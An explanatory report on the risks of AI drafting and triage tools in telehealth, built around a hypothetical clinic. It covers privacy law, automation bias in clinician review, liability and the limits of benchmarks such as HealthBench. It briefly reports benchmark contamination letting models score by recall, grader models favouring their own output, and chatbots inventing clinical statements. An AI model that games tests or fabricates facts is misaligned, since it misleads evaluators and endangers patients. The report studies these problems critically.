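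In the United States, HIPAA covers health insurers, the clearinghouses that process claims, and providers that send claims or similar transactions electronically. It also binds companies that handle identifiable health data for them. If Wrenfield bills insurers, it needs a contract with the product maker that limits what the maker does with patients' messages, and the maker needs a similar contract with the model developer. A telehealth company that takes only direct payments from patients may fall outside HIPAA.

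HIPAA doesn't normally apply when a person uses a consumer chatbot on her own account. If Wrenfield's patient copies her message and test results into a general chatbot, HIPAA doesn't protect that copy. Depending largely on its terms and settings, the chatbot company may store the conversation, let staff review it or use it to train later models. However, some states, including Washington, have their own rules on consumer health data, and European data protection law treats health data as sensitive regardless of who holds it.

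The Federal Trade Commission can also act against telehealth companies for unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2023 it accused BetterHelp, an online counselling company, of sharing customers' health information with companies such as Facebook for advertising after promising to keep it private, and BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million. The case did not involve generative AI, but a telehealth company that adds a chatbot would have far more intimate information to share.

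Lawrence and colleagues recommend telling people where a service stores their data, what it may use the data for, whether they can delete it, and when confidentiality ends, for example if someone is at immediate risk of suicide. Brodeur and colleagues went further. Hospital staff removed identifying details from the AMIE transcripts by hand, and a member of the study team checked the transcripts again before they went to Google. Manual review is feasible for 100 conversations but not for Wrenfield's 10,000 messages a year, so a commercial service has to rely more on collecting less data and deleting it sooner.

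### Security

An attacker who gets into a telehealth system can threaten patients' safety as well as their privacy, and altered data can be more dangerous than stolen data. If someone changed the medication list that Wrenfield's software reads, a nurse might approve a harmful reply because it matched the record. The risk is even greater in configuration C, where a false renewal could reach the pharmacy before anyone noticed.

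Patients also depend on the service staying available. A physical clinic can still see patients when its computers fail, but a telehealth company may have no other way to reach them. Many providers use the same product, and many products use the same model, so one breach or outage could affect patients at hundreds of clinics.

A review by Matsuoka and colleagues found that researchers have barely studied these risks in medical chatbots. General records show that health data breaches are a real danger, but not how much generative AI adds to it.

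### Judged harm and measured harm

Most of the error rates for advice, triage and crisis response are based on judgements of what the software wrote. Physicians rated the advice in the electronic consultations and set the correct answers for the triage cases. Language models scored the teenage and suicide conversations, with some human checks. These judgements can show that advice was dangerous, but not that anyone followed it and was harmed.

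*AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 virtual visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. Because the clinicians had seen the list first, this figure measures agreement with the AI rather than diagnostic accuracy, and may partly reflect the AI's influence on them.

The Kenyan trial is stronger evidence because it recorded how patients fared, but its software advised clinicians rather than patients. The AMIE study checked diagnoses against later charts, but a doctor saw nearly all the patients soon after the chat, so the study can't show what would have happened if they had relied on the software. The evidence on exclusion and loss of privacy comes from actual events, such as who enrolled in a study and whose records leaked.

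Direct evidence on triage is scarcer. Alamoudi and colleagues found no real-world study of a generative triage tool in primary care published up to November 2025. They found four studies of older tools, none of which assessed adverse events. One of the four, by Judson and colleagues in the United States, did however check whether patients went to an emergency department within 48 hours of using a Covid-19 triage tool. Two of the 16 who went had received less urgent advice. Of the patients advised to seek emergency care, 53% did not go.

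Whether a patient made a visit or stayed at home doesn't prove whether there was an emergency. Still, Wrenfield could do the same check cheaply by following up after two days with everyone it had advised to wait and asking whether they had needed urgent care. It should phone those who don't reply, because the patients who were harmed most may be the least able to answer a message.

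## Risks to clinicians, and what their review can catch

Wrenfield's hazard log includes the assumption that nurses catch seven in ten of the dangerous errors that reach them. Most frameworks rely on a similar assumption but don't give a number. The FDA exempts some decision support software because a professional can check its reasoning, California waives its disclosure rule for messages a licensed provider has reviewed, and Utah's renewal trial began with a physician approving every prescription.

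Review protects a patient from an error in a message only if the clinician notices the error, has time to look for it, has the information to recognise it, and is able and willing to overrule the software. If each of these four conditions held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, review would catch about 41% of errors (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

### Noticing the error

In 2025 Biro and colleagues published the experiment that comes closest to Wrenfield's configuration A. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' portal messages, four of which contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one draft had a typo in a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination, a third missed signs of a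 possible blood clot, and the fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis for a stomach bug.

For each of the four faulty drafts, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error. On average, physicians missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one caught all four. Between seven and nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four others edited it without correcting the error. Clinics therefore can't assume that an edited draft has been checked for errors.

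In the earlier comparison of risk scores, the missed heart attack ranked below over-triage when review caught seven in ten errors. If review caught only one in three, the missed heart attack's score would fall from 1,000 to 667, still above the 500 for over-triage.

The simulation was small and used fictitious patients. Tired doctors may overlook a blood clot even without AI, and because every participant worked from AI drafts, the simulation can't show whether the same physicians would have missed fewer problems when writing the replies themselves.

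*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases with optional help from ChatGPT. One group received error-free recommendations, while the researchers planted errors in three of the six cases for the other group. The physicians given faulty advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% in the other group, an adjusted difference of 14 points.

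That average includes the three cases with sound advice. If the whole loss came from the cases with faulty advice, it was about 28 points in each. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT. All the participants had the training, so the trial can't show how much the training helped.

Clinicians may be less likely to catch a tool's errors after it has worked well for them. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The study involved neither a language model nor telehealth, but Biro and colleagues suspected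 a similar effect in their own results, because most of their drafts were fine and physicians may have become less watchful.

Better models could therefore weaken review while still making patients safer. If a model's errors fell from 100 to 10 per 10,000 drafts, and reviewers caught a third of them instead of 70%, patients would receive about 7 wrong replies instead of 30. Most of the protection would then come from the model, and the clinic would have less reason to rely on its reviewers.

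Warnings can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked with ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in half the cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three different language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher, although the true gain could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9. Planted errors may be easier for this method to flag than natural ones, because several models might make the same natural mistake and the light would stay green.

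Showing clinicians the software's reasons seems less dependable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in wrong advice. This is a problem for the FDA's exemption, which relies on software showing a professional the basis for each recommendation.

### Time to look

A nurse who approves forty drafts an hour has 90 seconds for each one. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had 75 minutes for six cases, more than 12 minutes each, and faulty advice still misled them. Reading replies to all 10,000 of Wrenfield's yearly messages about symptoms would take 250 hours at 90 seconds each. Allowing five minutes each, enough time to open the record, would take more than 800 hours.

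The evidence that drafting tools free up that time is mixed. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the audit logs of 75 health professionals in New York City, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no response, so staff had more text to look at. Better instructions to the model raised use from 12% to 20%.

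Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports on a Dartmouth study of 146,000 portal conversations, which compared AI drafts with what physicians would write. The drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate details. Shryock concludes that they often create more editing work than they save. That may be right, but the study didn't measure how long doctors spend editing, which Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) leaves to future work.

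A wider review, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, covered 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In live use, few clinicians adopted the drafts, nearly all drafts needed editing, and measured time savings were inconsistent. Many clinicians still felt less burdened, perhaps because editing is less tiring than writing from scratch, but that feeling doesn't justify cutting staff.

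The case is better for AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports about 30% less documentation time per visit in one cardiology clinic, and cites a US evaluation in which self-reported burnout fell significantly within 30 days. Clinicians still have to read the notes, and *For the record* reports that editing each one took an average of 4.5 minutes in simulations.

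### The information to recognise it

Errors in notes matter to Wrenfield because its software reads staff notes when it drafts replies. In a study by Asgari and colleagues, summarised in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of them and an omission rate of 3.45%. They judged 44% of the hallucinations significant, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment. At that rate, a clinician who signed 20 notes of 40 sentences each in a day would face about five significant hallucinations. The rate covers 18 experimental configurations, so a finished product could do better or worse.

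Some of these errors are easy to catch, as when the cardiology clinic's scribe, working in Dutch, turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, or plant care. Others look like ordinary medical notes. After a patient described a history of cancer, the same scribe wrote advice to continue chemotherapy, an error that a hurried reader could easily miss.

The strongest evidence for review also comes from notes. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians checking a note can draw on their memory of the conversation, and speech recognition tends to garble words rather than invent plausible content. Someone reviewing a reply to a portal message has only the patient's message and the record. The same paper warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot in notes, as they are in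 replies.

Sometimes the clinician couldn't spot the error even with unlimited time. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note and the other 12. Of the ten mistakes in translating the patient's words, one scribe carried over eight and the other all ten. A clinician who doesn't speak the patient's language would have no reason to correct these. Wrenfield's nurses would be in the same position if a patient's kidney test result were held at another clinic, where neither they nor the software could see it.

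Clinicians also differ in how much they correct. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British general practitioners, 141 of whom were using AI scribes. Of these users, 44% found errors in 10–30% of their documentation. Nearly all documentation was corrected by 41% of users, while 16% corrected a tenth or less. The error figure includes only errors that the doctors noticed.

### Overruling the software, and heeding it

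Clinicians can usually reject a suggestion, but they may reject good ones. The best evidence comes from the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, a tool that comments on clinical officers' notes. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 of its most serious alerts. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts judged 716 of these decisions unjustified. Since they rated the advice safe and appropriate in 918 cases, at least 634 of the unjustified decisions involved good advice.

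Algorithm aversion looks like the opposite of automation bias. An August 2026 article in Medical Economics describes it as a tendency to override a machine even after hearing that it is more accurate, and reports that it is strongest among highly trained experts. The article also cites a review of 52 clinical studies that found teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone.

An older trial fits this pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave physicians GPT-4 to help them diagnose written cases. The model did not significantly improve their reasoning, although *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that it did well on its own.

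Effort may explain why clinicians accept bad drafts and ignore good alerts. A nurse can send a fluent draft with one click, while acting on an alert means ordering a test or changing a plan. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* reports that when AI Consult's alerts arrived late in testing, clinicians had often already explained the next steps to the patient and felt uncomfortable reversing them. The developers changed the timing over several rounds. Wrenfield could make the safe choice the easier one. For example, the software could block any draft about chest symptoms from being sent until the nurse had recorded how long the symptoms had lasted and whether the patient was breathless.

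### Clinicians and AI together

The most encouraging results come from having the software review the clinician's work. AI Consult comments only after the clinical officer has written something, so the officer forms a view first. In the earlier study of the tool, which covered 39,849 visits, officers who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Employees of the clinics and of OpenAI wrote the paper. In the later randomised trial, officers with the tool also recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans, but the trial did not show that their patients did better. Wrenfield could copy this arrangement by having nurses write the replies and the software check them. That might catch a missing mention of lisinopril, but Wrenfield would lose most of the hoped-for time savings.

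*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) covers 461 video visits at Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent care clinic in the United States. Patients answered about 25 questions in a chat, and K Health software then suggested a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals to the physician. Reviewers, who spent about 20 minutes on each case, rated the software's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' decisions optimal in 67.1%. They rated the software's recommendations potentially harmful in 2.8% of visits and the physicians' decisions potentially harmful in 4.6%.

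K Health funded the study, its employees did the rating, and the reviewers knew which recommendations came from the software. The sample also left out 133 visits in which the software gave no advice because its confidence was low. Most importantly, physicians had to scroll down to see the suggestions, and nobody knows how many did. The study can therefore compare the software with physicians but can't show what either added to the other. Physicians adjusted better than the software to new information during the visit.

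Google has tested having physicians review its AMIE system's work after the conversation ends, an arrangement that suits asynchronous telehealth. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, had actors play patients in 60 text consultations. AMIE took the history but was not supposed to give individual advice, and a second model checked each reply for such advice. AMIE then wrote a clinical note and a draft message, and an experienced physician could edit both before approving the message or asking for a follow-up consultation. Early-career physicians, and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, did AMIE's job under the same limits.

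AMIE asked about more warning signs than either human group, but covered only 64% of them. It followed the ban on giving advice in 90% of consultations. Independent physicians rated the overall result after review favourably in 68% of AMIE's cases, compared with 35% and 43% for the two human groups. Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing AMIE's work than physicians in an earlier study spent on a full text consultation.

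The reviewers' edits improved the quality of AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and reduced it in 13. Independent physicians thought the final decision was right in only half of the cases. The gains seem to have come mostly from AMIE's thorough questioning. The clinicians in the comparison groups were also working under unfamiliar rules, which may have made them look worse.

Physicians may contribute more to treatment plans than to diagnosis. In the Boston study of AMIE with real patients, Brodeur and colleagues found that the physicians' plans were more practical and more cost-effective than AMIE's, and about as safe. But a physician watched every chat live, which uses more of doctors' time than it saves.

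| Study | AI system | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Zeltzer and colleagues | Machine-learning models and rules, not a language model | Telehealth, real video visits |
| *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* | Language model (GPT-4o) | Clinics in Kenya, in person |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Language model (GPT-4o) | Clinics in Kenya, in person |
| Vedadi and colleagues | Language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | Simulated telehealth by text, with actors |
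| Brodeur and colleagues | Language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Remote text chat with real patients, then a visit in person or by telehealth |

None of these studies tested the arrangement Wrenfield plans for configuration A, in which a language model drafts replies to real patients and busy nurses approve them.

Automation bias may also be weaker in ordinary practice than in experiments with planted errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped prepare patients' consultations. Physicians' notes from visits with the chatbot were almost indistinguishable from those without it, so the researchers concluded that the doctors were not simply copying its assessments. The similarity also leaves it unclear how much those assessments helped.

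### Loss of skill and of autonomy

Review depends on skills that the software may weaken. A nurse who has spent two years approving drafts about coughs may no longer think of lisinopril as a possible cause when a draft leaves it out. The Medical Economics article reports that researchers have documented a similar loss of skill among endoscopists who worked with AI-assisted colonoscopy. That work involves a different technology and skill, and for language models in telehealth the loss is still mostly a reasonable worry rather than a documented effect.

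Results from the Kenyan clinics hint at the opposite. During the first AI Consult study, the share of visits that began with a serious alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers who had the tool. They may have learned to practise better, or only to write down what the tool looks for. The randomised trial lasted less than three months, too short to settle this, and Agweyu and colleagues warn that sustained reliance could erode skills. Wrenfield could have each nurse answer one message in ten without a draft, which would keep their skills in use and show what they catch unaided.

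There is less evidence on autonomy. Agweyu and colleagues cite interviews in which clinical officers described AI Consult as an aid that preserved their autonomy. Officers had to acknowledge a serious alert before continuing, but could then do as they thought best. A telehealth company could allow the same freedom but undermine it by requiring forty replies an hour, because a nurse who disagreed with many drafts would miss the target.

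### Who answers for a wrong suggestion

In a US malpractice case, the patient must generally show that the clinician's care fell below a reasonable standard and that this caused the harm. A nurse who approves a draft advising an antacid for chest tightness has probably fallen below that standard, and it is not much of a defence that software wrote the draft. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* takes the same view of notes, for which the clinician "remains fully responsible".

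Rejecting a correct suggestion is legally riskier for a clinician than rejecting a wrong one, which exposes her to liability only if her own alternative does harm. The court would still ask what a reasonable clinician would have done, but the patient's lawyer could point to a log showing that she dismissed the software's alert. Clinicians who worry about that log may start to accept advice they doubt, so fear of liability could increase automation bias. In the British survey, half of the doctors using scribes were slightly concerned about legal risk.

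The employer is usually liable for its staff's negligence as well, and may itself be negligent if it sets an impossible pace. A patient could also sue the product maker, but US courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product under product liability law. The maker can also argue that a trained professional stood between its software and the patient. That argument is unavailable in configuration C, where no professional sees the renewal before it takes effect.

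Vaidya reports that some provider groups want the makers of these tools to carry the responsibility. The portal-message simulation strengthens their case. If most physicians miss an error, holding the physician liable compensates the patient but does little to prevent the next error.

Developers have tended to design their products so that responsibility falls on the clinician. The paper on AI Consult, which OpenAI employees co-wrote, stresses that every final decision remains the clinician's. Vedadi and colleagues, most of them at Google, propose that the reviewing physician remain accountable for the diagnosis and plan. ATA Action takes a middle position, proposing to divide responsibility according to control. Developers have a fair point that they don't know the patient, set the staffing or decide whether a nurse opens the record.

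Dividing responsibility by control is the most sensible of these positions, provided that control includes setting the conditions of review. Suppose the woman with the cough receives a reply that doesn't mention lisinopril, and she coughs for another three months. If her medication list was on the screen and the nurse had time to read it, the nurse should answer for the omission. If the software failed to load the list, the product maker should. If Wrenfield allowed only 90 seconds a message, Wrenfield should, even though the nurse's name is on the reply.

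## How well tests before deployment predict results with patients

Wrenfield could measure how often its nurses catch errors by planting faulty drafts in a practice inbox. That rate might not hold when the nurses are busy and real patients are waiting, and results from most tests of the software itself might not hold with patients either. The frameworks disagree about how much anyone can know before launch, so they also disagree about how much testing should be done by then.

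### Test first, or launch small and watch

The main argument for testing before deployment is that a mistake in a test harms nobody. Testers can also simulate emergencies with actors or written cases instead of waiting for them to occur in a live service. Adam Mahdi, senior author on the British experiment with 1,298 adults, argues in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) that AI systems need rigorous testing with real users, much as new medicines need clinical trials.

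The argument for a limited launch with close monitoring is that no test reproduces real patients. Delay also harms people who can't reach a clinician, and the system may change within a year of passing its tests. Brodeur and colleagues describe one such arrangement at Alan Health, where a physician must rate every reply from the company's chatbot within 15 minutes. That is soon enough to correct most bad advice about a cough, but it may be too late for a patient who is having a stroke.

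The two approaches can work together. In the Boston study of Google's AMIE system, Brodeur's team stopped recruiting after ten patients and read all the data before continuing. How much testing should come before those first ten patients depends on how well the tests predict clinical results.

### How HealthBench scores a reply

HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI published in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations. *Medmarks* (2026) explains that most are synthetic. Physicians listed types of situations, and a language model wrote conversations to match. Others came from physicians' attempts to make models fail and from common health searches on Google. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the next reply.

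A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote a separate checklist for each conversation. The checklists contain 48,562 criteria in total, about ten per conversation. According to TechRound, each criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty. Another language model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria the reply meets, and the score is the points earned as a share of the points available.

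Suppose a conversation ends with a man asking whether an antacid would help his chest tightness. The checklist might give 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance, 5 for asking about breathlessness and 5 for plain language. A reply that earns only the ambulance points scores 10 out of 20, the same as a reply that asks about breathlessness in plain language but never mentions an ambulance. A clinic comparing products should therefore ask for the results on emergencies separately.

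The automated grading is about as good as grading by physicians, but physicians do not always agree on grades. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians was 0.709 on a scale where 1 is perfect, close to the physicians' agreement with one another. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the cases they graded. Above a certain level, a higher score may mean only that a model's answers match the preferences of the physicians who wrote the checklist.

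Scores depend on which model does the grading. *MeditronFO* (2026) used Google's Gemma model for this. Gemma agreed with physicians slightly better than the physicians agreed with one another, but it was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on some kinds of criteria. For that reason, the paper does not compare its results with published ones. A product maker that quotes a HealthBench score should name the model that graded the answers.

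Checklists are also poor at catching invented facts. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) inserted hallucinations into answers, graded the original and altered versions separately, and identified hallucinations as a blind spot of this kind of grading. Physicians can write a criterion for recommending an ambulance, but they can't anticipate every false statement a model might make. A reply to Wrenfield's patient that invents a normal kidney test could meet every criterion on the list.

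### What a high score can hide

A model that saw the test questions during training, a problem called contamination, may score well by recalling answers it couldn't have worked out for a new patient. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) suggests that contamination helps explain why models with excellent benchmark results have disappointed in practice. HealthBench is public, so any model trained after its release could have seen its questions. Some newer benchmarks, such as *LiveMedBench* (2026), aim to avoid contamination, but they stay uncontaminated only while their questions are newer than the models' training data.

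On a saturated benchmark, where most models already score near the top, small gaps between them mean little. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that a change of wording or contamination could produce a gap of the same size. OpenAI's own figures for two of its older models show the effect:

| Test | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, all 5,000 conversations | 32.0% | 59.8% |
| HealthBench Hard, 1,000 difficult conversations | 0.0% | 31.6% |
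| HealthBench Consensus, 3,671 conversations | 88.7% | 92.8% |

The Consensus set uses 34 criteria that several physicians validated for critical behaviours, such as sending someone to emergency care. It therefore covers what matters most to a telehealth service, but it barely separates a weak model from a much stronger one. A near-maximum score isn't evidence of safety either, since a score of 92.8% still misses about 7% of the available credit.

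OpenAI has since released a harder successor, HealthBench Professional. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 outside it, while answers written by physicians scored 43.7. OpenAI built both the test and the product, and *When Rubrics Fail* adds that the benchmark's recommended grader is GPT-5.4 itself. *EvidenceAgentBench* notes that language models tend to favour their own output when judging. The result may be right, but the FDA's August proposal for independent graders is meant to prevent this arrangement.

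A single run per question doesn't show how much a model's answers vary. *GardenBench* (2026) cites work by Mehta in which AI agents succeeded 60% of the time on a single run but only 25% when they had to succeed in eight runs in a row. If every task had the same 60% chance on each run, only about 2% would have passed all eight (0.6⁸ ≈ 0.017), so the agents must have been dependable on some tasks and erratic on many others. The 60% figure doesn't show which tasks were which. HealthBench has the same problem. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that average scores doubled within a year, yet worst-case performance was a third lower.

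An average score also doesn't show whether a model's answers depend on how patients word their questions. Suppose testers put 100 cases to Wrenfield's software in five wordings each, and it answers 450 of the 500 messages correctly. The 50 errors might all fall on the same ten cases, which a developer could study and fix. They might instead fall on 50 different cases, so that half the patients could get a wrong answer depending on how they worded their message. Accuracy is 90% in both situations. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends also reporting how often a model is right for every wording of a question, which would be 90% in the first situation and 50% in the second.

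### Patients made of software

HealthBench fixes the whole conversation up to the last message, so it can't show how a model's questions affect what a patient says next. Simulations in which software plays the patient can show this. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI*, Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026) generated 500 conversations between simulated patients and a chatbot that takes a history and recommends an antidepressant. They based the framework on the parts of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management guidance that cover identifying and measuring risks.

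The researchers first built a medical profile for each simulated patient, using the health records of 58,446 people with major depression from All of Us, a US research programme. An algorithm chose an age and gender, then added diagnoses, medicines and procedures that helped predict whether someone would respond to a particular antidepressant. It rejected a new item if combining it with one already in the profile made a response more than seven times as likely as the existing item alone, or less than about two-thirds as likely. It then added a few less predictive details for variety. The finished profiles had about eight medical facts each, compared with about 99 in a typical All of Us record.

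The researchers then varied how the patients spoke and behaved. There were five styles of speech:

- A patient with limited health literacy might mention "my morning pill" for nerves.
- A patient with functional literacy would say that she takes Prozac every morning.
- A proficient patient would report 20 milligrams of fluoxetine daily, which is the same drug.
- A depressed patient gave short, flat answers.
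- A patient with illness anxiety disorder, a persistent fear of being seriously ill, gave long and repetitive ones.

GPT-4.1 played the patients, who could also be cooperative, distracted or hostile. For each question from the chatbot, it picked the relevant facts from the patient's profile and used them to write a reply in the patient's style. The team tested 60 medical profiles in all five styles with cooperative behaviour, and in all three behaviours with functional literacy. A smaller set of conversations combined every style with every behaviour.

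A psychology graduate and a registered nurse checked whether the simulated patients had stated their medical facts correctly in 100 of the conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same labels to the full set and rated 96.6% of 8,210 statements accurate. The graduate's and nurse's labels agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and Claude's labels agreed with theirs about as well (0.78).

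Nearly every statement was accurate, however, so a judge who approved everything would also have looked reliable. The researchers therefore replaced 292 facts with near misses, such as prehypertension in place of hypertension. On these, agreement fell to 0.30 between the two people and 0.24 between Claude and the people. This result is a reason for caution about all automated grading in this field. The judges were good at telling a hostile patient from a polite one but poor at spotting a slightly wrong diagnosis, the kind of error a language model is likely to make.

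The chatbot did much worse with patients who spoke plainly. It had to match each patient's words to a standard list of medical terms, and it used only its top match when recommending a drug. The top match was correct for 47.6% of facts from patients with limited literacy, 69.6% with functional literacy and 81.9% with proficient literacy. The drug recommendations were also less accurate for patients with limited literacy. Among cooperative patients, the accuracy score (F1, where 1 is perfect) was 0.48 for those with limited literacy and 0.73 for those with proficient literacy.

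A question such as "Is that the fluoxetine?" might recover many of the lost facts, because across all patients the correct term was the top match 65.9% of the time but among the top 20 matches 80.2% of the time. The chatbot missed about 16% of medicines, compared with 7% of medical facts overall. A service like Wrenfield, which has to know whether a patient takes lisinopril, would want to check for missed medicines first.

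Shawon and colleagues haven't yet compared their simulated patients with real ones, though they plan a trial. There are reasons to expect differences. The simulated patients mentioned 95% of the facts in their profiles at some point, whereas real people forget things, hide them or don't realise that they matter. A tenth of the statements made by distracted simulated patients had no basis in their profiles. GPT-4.1 ran both the simulated patients and the chatbot, so they may have shared habits of expression that made them understand each other unusually well.

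The 47.6% is therefore a poor forecast of how often the chatbot would misunderstand a real person with limited literacy, and the true figure could well be worse. The 34-point gap between groups is more useful because it came from the same patients with the same facts, and it gives the developer a specific reason to recruit people with limited literacy for the next test. A benchmark of single replies written in fluent English would have shown no gap.

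### Real people with good models

In Bean and colleagues' experiment, people using three models did far worse than the models did alone, which shows that tests without human users can miss a lot. The researchers also concluded that neither exam-style benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted how people would fail.

Incomplete messages and inconsistent answers explain part of the gap. The University of Oxford adds that the models often mixed good and bad suggestions in one reply, so people had to work out which to believe. Software that asked better questions might fill in missing information, but this problem arises when the right answer is already on the screen. A test that gives credit whenever a reply contains the correct condition would count such a reply as a success.

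The gap was about 60 points for naming a condition but only about 12 for choosing what to do. The models alone were mediocre at the second task, so the scores had less room to fall. People can also make a sensible decision without a diagnosis. Someone with a sudden, terrible headache, for example, may go to hospital whatever diagnosis the chatbot gives. The smaller gap is the relevant one for Wrenfield's configuration B, which gives advice on urgency and no diagnosis. It is still large enough to make a product's score when tested alone a bad estimate of its results with patients.

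The experiment is limited because its participants were only pretending to be ill, working from ten written scenarios that ranged from a common cold to a bleed on the brain. Patients in real pain can describe it from experience but may also be frightened or confused, so it's hard to say whether they would do better or worse. That doesn't weaken the case for including people in the test. Wrenfield could spend an afternoon or two having 50 of its own patients use the software with invented symptoms, and learn things it couldn't learn from a benchmark.

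### From actors to a live clinic

Google has tested AMIE first with actors and then with patients, which is unusual. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, trained actors consulted either AMIE or a primary care physician by text, using 159 case scenarios. Specialist physicians rated AMIE better on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors preferred it on 25 of 26. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, a later study with simulated patients over several visits, found no area in which the physicians did better.

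In the Boston clinic the results were more modest:

| Measure | Simulated consultations | Live clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | AMIE more accurate than physicians | No significant difference |
| Management plans | Physicians ahead in no area | Physicians' plans more practical and cost-effective |
| Conversation, rated by physicians | High | Also high |
| Conversation, rated by patients or actors | Very high | Good, but lower than with actors |
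| Emergencies | Included in AMIE's training | None occurred |

AMIE still conversed well with real patients, but it lost most of its advantage over physicians. That doesn't necessarily mean it performed worse. In the earlier tests, the physicians had to work by text chat, which few of them normally do. In the clinic, they could examine the patient and read the record, and they also had AMIE's transcript. The earlier comparison therefore made AMIE look better than it would in practice, which matters for any regulator that adopts the "median clinician" as its standard.

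One part of the Boston study was in effect a shadow deployment. AMIE wrote a management plan for each patient, and the researchers stored it without showing it to the patient or the doctor. Evaluators who didn't know the source of each plan compared it with the doctor's and found no significant difference in safety. This is an easy way to learn whether a plan is sensible.

AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. The final diagnosis was among the top three in 75% of cases and first in 56%. A doctor preparing for a visit can make good use of the full list, but the 56% figure is the relevant one for a service that has to give a patient one answer.

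Testing in the clinic also revealed problems that simulations would not have found. In 16 of the 60 surveys that doctors returned, they reported having no chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the visit, partly because research staff had to email the documents. Fewer than half the patients trusted the system to keep their information confidential.

The Lancet published the study in October 2026, according to Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). Reports differ on how often the supervising doctors had to step in. The March preprint lists three occasions, while *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that doctors corrected or added information to as many as six chats, including one with a made-up statement. The patients knew that a doctor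 was watching, and none of them needed emergency care, so the study doesn't show how AMIE handles a real emergency.

Similarly, in the Kenyan studies of AI Consult, the better decisions seen in the first study recurred in the randomised trial but brought patients no clear benefit. The earlier results in both programmes predicted the software's performance on its task fairly well, but they were a poor guide to how much difference it would make.

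Larger-scale evidence may come from a trial in virtual care. Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced it in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. The trial, run with the US provider Included Health, will compare Google's AI with standard practice among consenting patients across the country. In August, Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* described the trial as still under way. The trial is closer to Wrenfield's situation than anything published so far.

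### When the model changes

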